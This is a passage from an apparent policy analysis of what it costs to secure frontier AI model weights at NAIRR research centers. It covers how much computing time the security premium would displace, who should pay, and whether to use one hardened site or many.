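The budget that the task force proposed for the NAIRR would easily have covered one protected center, but a conversion could use up nearly all the money Congress appropriated.

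### The computing time that security would replace

Money spent on guards could buy computing time instead. A $50,000 chip that runs for five years costs $1.14 an hour. If it draws 2 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about 16 cents an hour. The total is $1.30 an hour, excluding buildings and staff. At that rate, the premium would buy the following amounts of computing time.

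| | Enclave | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | $4.0–9.3 million | $7.6–28.9 million |
| Chip-hours it could buy | 3.1–7.2 million | 5.8–22 million |
| Chip-hours the protected machine provides | 2.2 million | 21.9 million |
| Premium as a share of that capacity | 140–330% | 27–101% |

At the high estimate, protecting a machine would cost a university as much as running a second one of the same size. The cloud company Voltage Park gave the NAIRR pilot one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to NSF. The enclave's added cost would buy three to seven million such hours every year.

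If a typical research project needed 20,000 chip-hours, the conversion premium would fund about 290 to 1,100 projects a year. The NAIRR pilot has connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. Many NAIRR users probably need much less than 20,000 chip-hours, so the number of people affected could be higher.

Security spending takes money from public research computing only if the same budget could pay for either. An AI company that paid to protect its model would probably not have given the money to chemists otherwise. Scientists might also value being able to query a leading model more than the same sum spent on ordinary computing, especially if they had no other access to the model. Security spending is hardest to defend when a science agency pays for it out of a fixed research budget.

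### Who should pay

A university that pays for its own security keeps its independence, because a company that paid for it could threaten to stop if the center published an unwelcome finding about the company's model. But few universities could afford that security. One that tried would be tempted to cut night analysts or red-team tests when money was short, which would leave the center easy to steal from.

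An alternative is to charge the AI company, since it owns the weights and can afford the bill. Nevo doubts that companies will pay enough voluntarily. They bear only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state planted for use in a war would not reduce the company's peacetime profits. Competition also discourages spending, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not.

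Nevo supports this with the companies' published commitments as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI made no concrete security commitments even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies may have strengthened their plans since, but his point about incentives does not depend on any one policy.

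A security rule that applied to every leading company would remove the competitive disadvantage of spending on security. IAPS suggests a gentler approach, a security standard that governments could use in purchasing and export rules and companies could use to reassure investors, insurers and customers. Companies would then have a commercial reason to pay for a certified host. Neither approach would make companies account for the full harm to the public, so they would probably still spend too little on defending against the most capable states.

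That gap is the main argument for government funding. A government can also provide things a company cannot buy, such as intelligence on likely attackers and tests by its own hackers. Opponents can fairly object that taxpayers would be protecting the property of some of the world's richest companies. Public money also does not guarantee better security, as the breaches at US intelligence agencies show.

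Unreliable funding is a more practical objection. Guards and analysts need salaries every year, but NAIRR received only 7 percent of its proposed yearly funding, and the 2027 budget is still unsettled two months into the fiscal year. A center that depended on annual appropriations could lose part of its security team while it still held the model weights.

Splitting the costs would avoid most of these problems. For an enclave, the government could pay the one-off costs of $6.7 million to $28.2 million, which suit a single grant, and other centers could reuse the resulting design. The company could pay the running costs of $3.3 million to $6.5 million a year. To protect the center's independence, it could put five years of running costs, $16.5 million to $32.5 million, into a trust before the weights arrive. If the company stopped paying, the center would then have time to destroy its copy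 of the weights before the guards left. The university would provide the room and the power.

### One hardened site or many

A single site spreads the cost of its guard posts over more chips. Ten enclaves would have a combined premium of $400 million to $930 million over ten years. One new building with the same number of chips would have a premium of $74 million to $274 million, roughly a quarter as much. It could also support work that an enclave can't, such as fine-tuning.

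Using a single site also leaves fewer copies to steal. If ten sites held the same model, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen over ten years, the chance of theft from at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If the sites shared a design, they would tend to fail together, so the chance would be lower, but it would still be at least 5 percent, the risk at a single site.

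The US mostly spreads its science funding across many sites rather than concentrating it in one. Bruch describes the NAIRR operations center as part of a national strategy to integrate leading existing capabilities instead of building isolated infrastructure. NSF is offering roughly $100 million for about ten state and regional AI hubs, with at most one award per state, according to Granted's *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026). Spreading the money builds skills in more places and prevents a single accident or administrator from cutting off everyone's access.

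These are good reasons to spread ordinary computing, but they apply less well to guarded weights. A hub's share of about $10 million would cover the premium of one enclave for only one to two and a half years, and Granted reports that the program pays for people, not AI chips. Researchers also don't need to be near a hosted model to query it. If the site used one-way links like those in RAND's design, the NAIRR portal could collect questions from across the country and pass them on in batches.

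Using several sites makes more sense when each holds a different company's model. With ten models at ten sites and a 5 percent risk at each, the expected loss is half a model. Putting all ten at one site with the same risk gives the same expected loss, but with a 5 percent chance of losing all ten at once. A single site would also attract more determined attackers, so some of the money saved on guards should go into stronger defenses.

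The full-scale facilities that Nevo wants the government to build would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Even at $20 billion, the lowest sum that phrase could mean, they would cost about 17 times the Energy Department's request for its new AI office. A single site the size of the reference center would be far cheaper, and the department could put it at a laboratory that already has fences, armed guards and cleared staff. Sharing the laboratory's guards could save up to $2.2 million a year. Under this arrangement, however, the university would no longer own the site, and AI companies and foreign researchers would have to accept the US government as the neutral host.
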